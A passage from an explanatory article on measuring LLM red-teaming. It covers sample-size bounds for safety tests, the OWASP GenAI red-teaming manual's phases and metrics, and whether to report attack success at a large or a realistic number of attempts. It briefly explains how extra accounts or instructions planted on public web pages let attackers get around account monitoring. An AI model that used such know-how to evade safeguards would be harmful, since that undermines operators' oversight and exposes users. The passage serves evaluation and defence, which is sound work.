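In the card's conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, the older Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt, with a margin of 14 points. With the prompt Anthropic uses in its consumer product, it did so 100% of the time, with no margin. If the first margin is a 95% interval, it implies a sample of roughly 48 conversations. Finding no failures in a sample of that size would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%.

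Repeated scenarios complicate this further. The same card describes an influence-operations test with ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If all 160 conversations were clean, the bound would be about 1.9%, but it could be as high as 17% if conversations from the same scenario tended to succeed or fail together. Reports should give the number of both scenarios and conversations, as this card does, and calculate the bound from the scenarios unless the conversations clearly vary.

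Published manuals cover the red-teaming process more fully than the statistics of stopping. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on 20 October. The manual sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, wrote in July that the draft's reporting phase used attack success rate, recall (the grader's sensitivity), false-positive rate and pass@k, the counterpart of ASR@N.

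Those measures closely match the entries for attempts and grader errors in the retailer's table. None of the eight phases specifically covers when to stop, so a team that follows them still has to add its threshold and measurement sample to the plan. With a language model, a finding that recurs in three of 20 repeats is still real, and the report should give that rate instead of discarding the finding as unreproducible.

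NeuralTrust adds that the draft turned successful attacks into regression tests, which developers run again after each change. These tests help catch fixes that later stop working. But Anthropic's tests with Anvil showed that replaying attacks is a weak form of search, so passing every regression test isn't a reason to skip discovery on a new version. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) makes record keeping during the tests a separate step. The retailer would need such records to fill in its table, since nobody can reconstruct the number of attempts per goal from a list of successes.

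### Large N or a realistic budget

Should the headline be the success rate after thousands of attempts, or after as many as a real attacker would make?

The case for a large N is that attempts are cheap and attackers can automate them. One success may be enough, because the attacker can reuse or share it. Small budgets can also lead testers to rank attacks incorrectly, as happened in the tests on GPT-4.1-mini. In a service with millions of users, a failure that needs 1,000 attempts will occur even if nobody is trying to cause it.

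The case for a realistic budget is that ASR@N approaches 100% for any goal that isn't strictly impossible, so a large enough N makes all systems look equally vulnerable. A larger N also gives the grader more chances to flag something by mistake, and real attackers may not get thousands of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the operator has a 5% chance of noticing an unsuccessful attempt and closing the account. The attacker then succeeds before losing the account about 17% of the time, whereas ASR@200 would be 87%. Reporting only ASR@200 would hide the value of the monitoring.

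That argument depends on accounts being hard to replace. With ten accounts, the same attacker's chance rises to about 84%, close to the large-N figure. Monitoring individual accounts may not limit prompt injection at all, because an attacker who plants instructions on a public web page gets a new attempt whenever someone's agent reads it. A popular page could provide thousands of attempts in a day.

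The better headline figure is therefore the success rate at the number of attempts an attacker could plausibly make before someone stops them, and the report should explain the choice of that number. It might be 20 for an attack that needs a verified account, but could be 10,000 or more for one that works through public web pages. The report should also show the full curve of success rate against attempts, up to the largest N measured, so that readers who expect a more persistent attacker can look up their own figure. Anything beyond that N is a forecast, from SABER or a similar method, and the report should label it as one.
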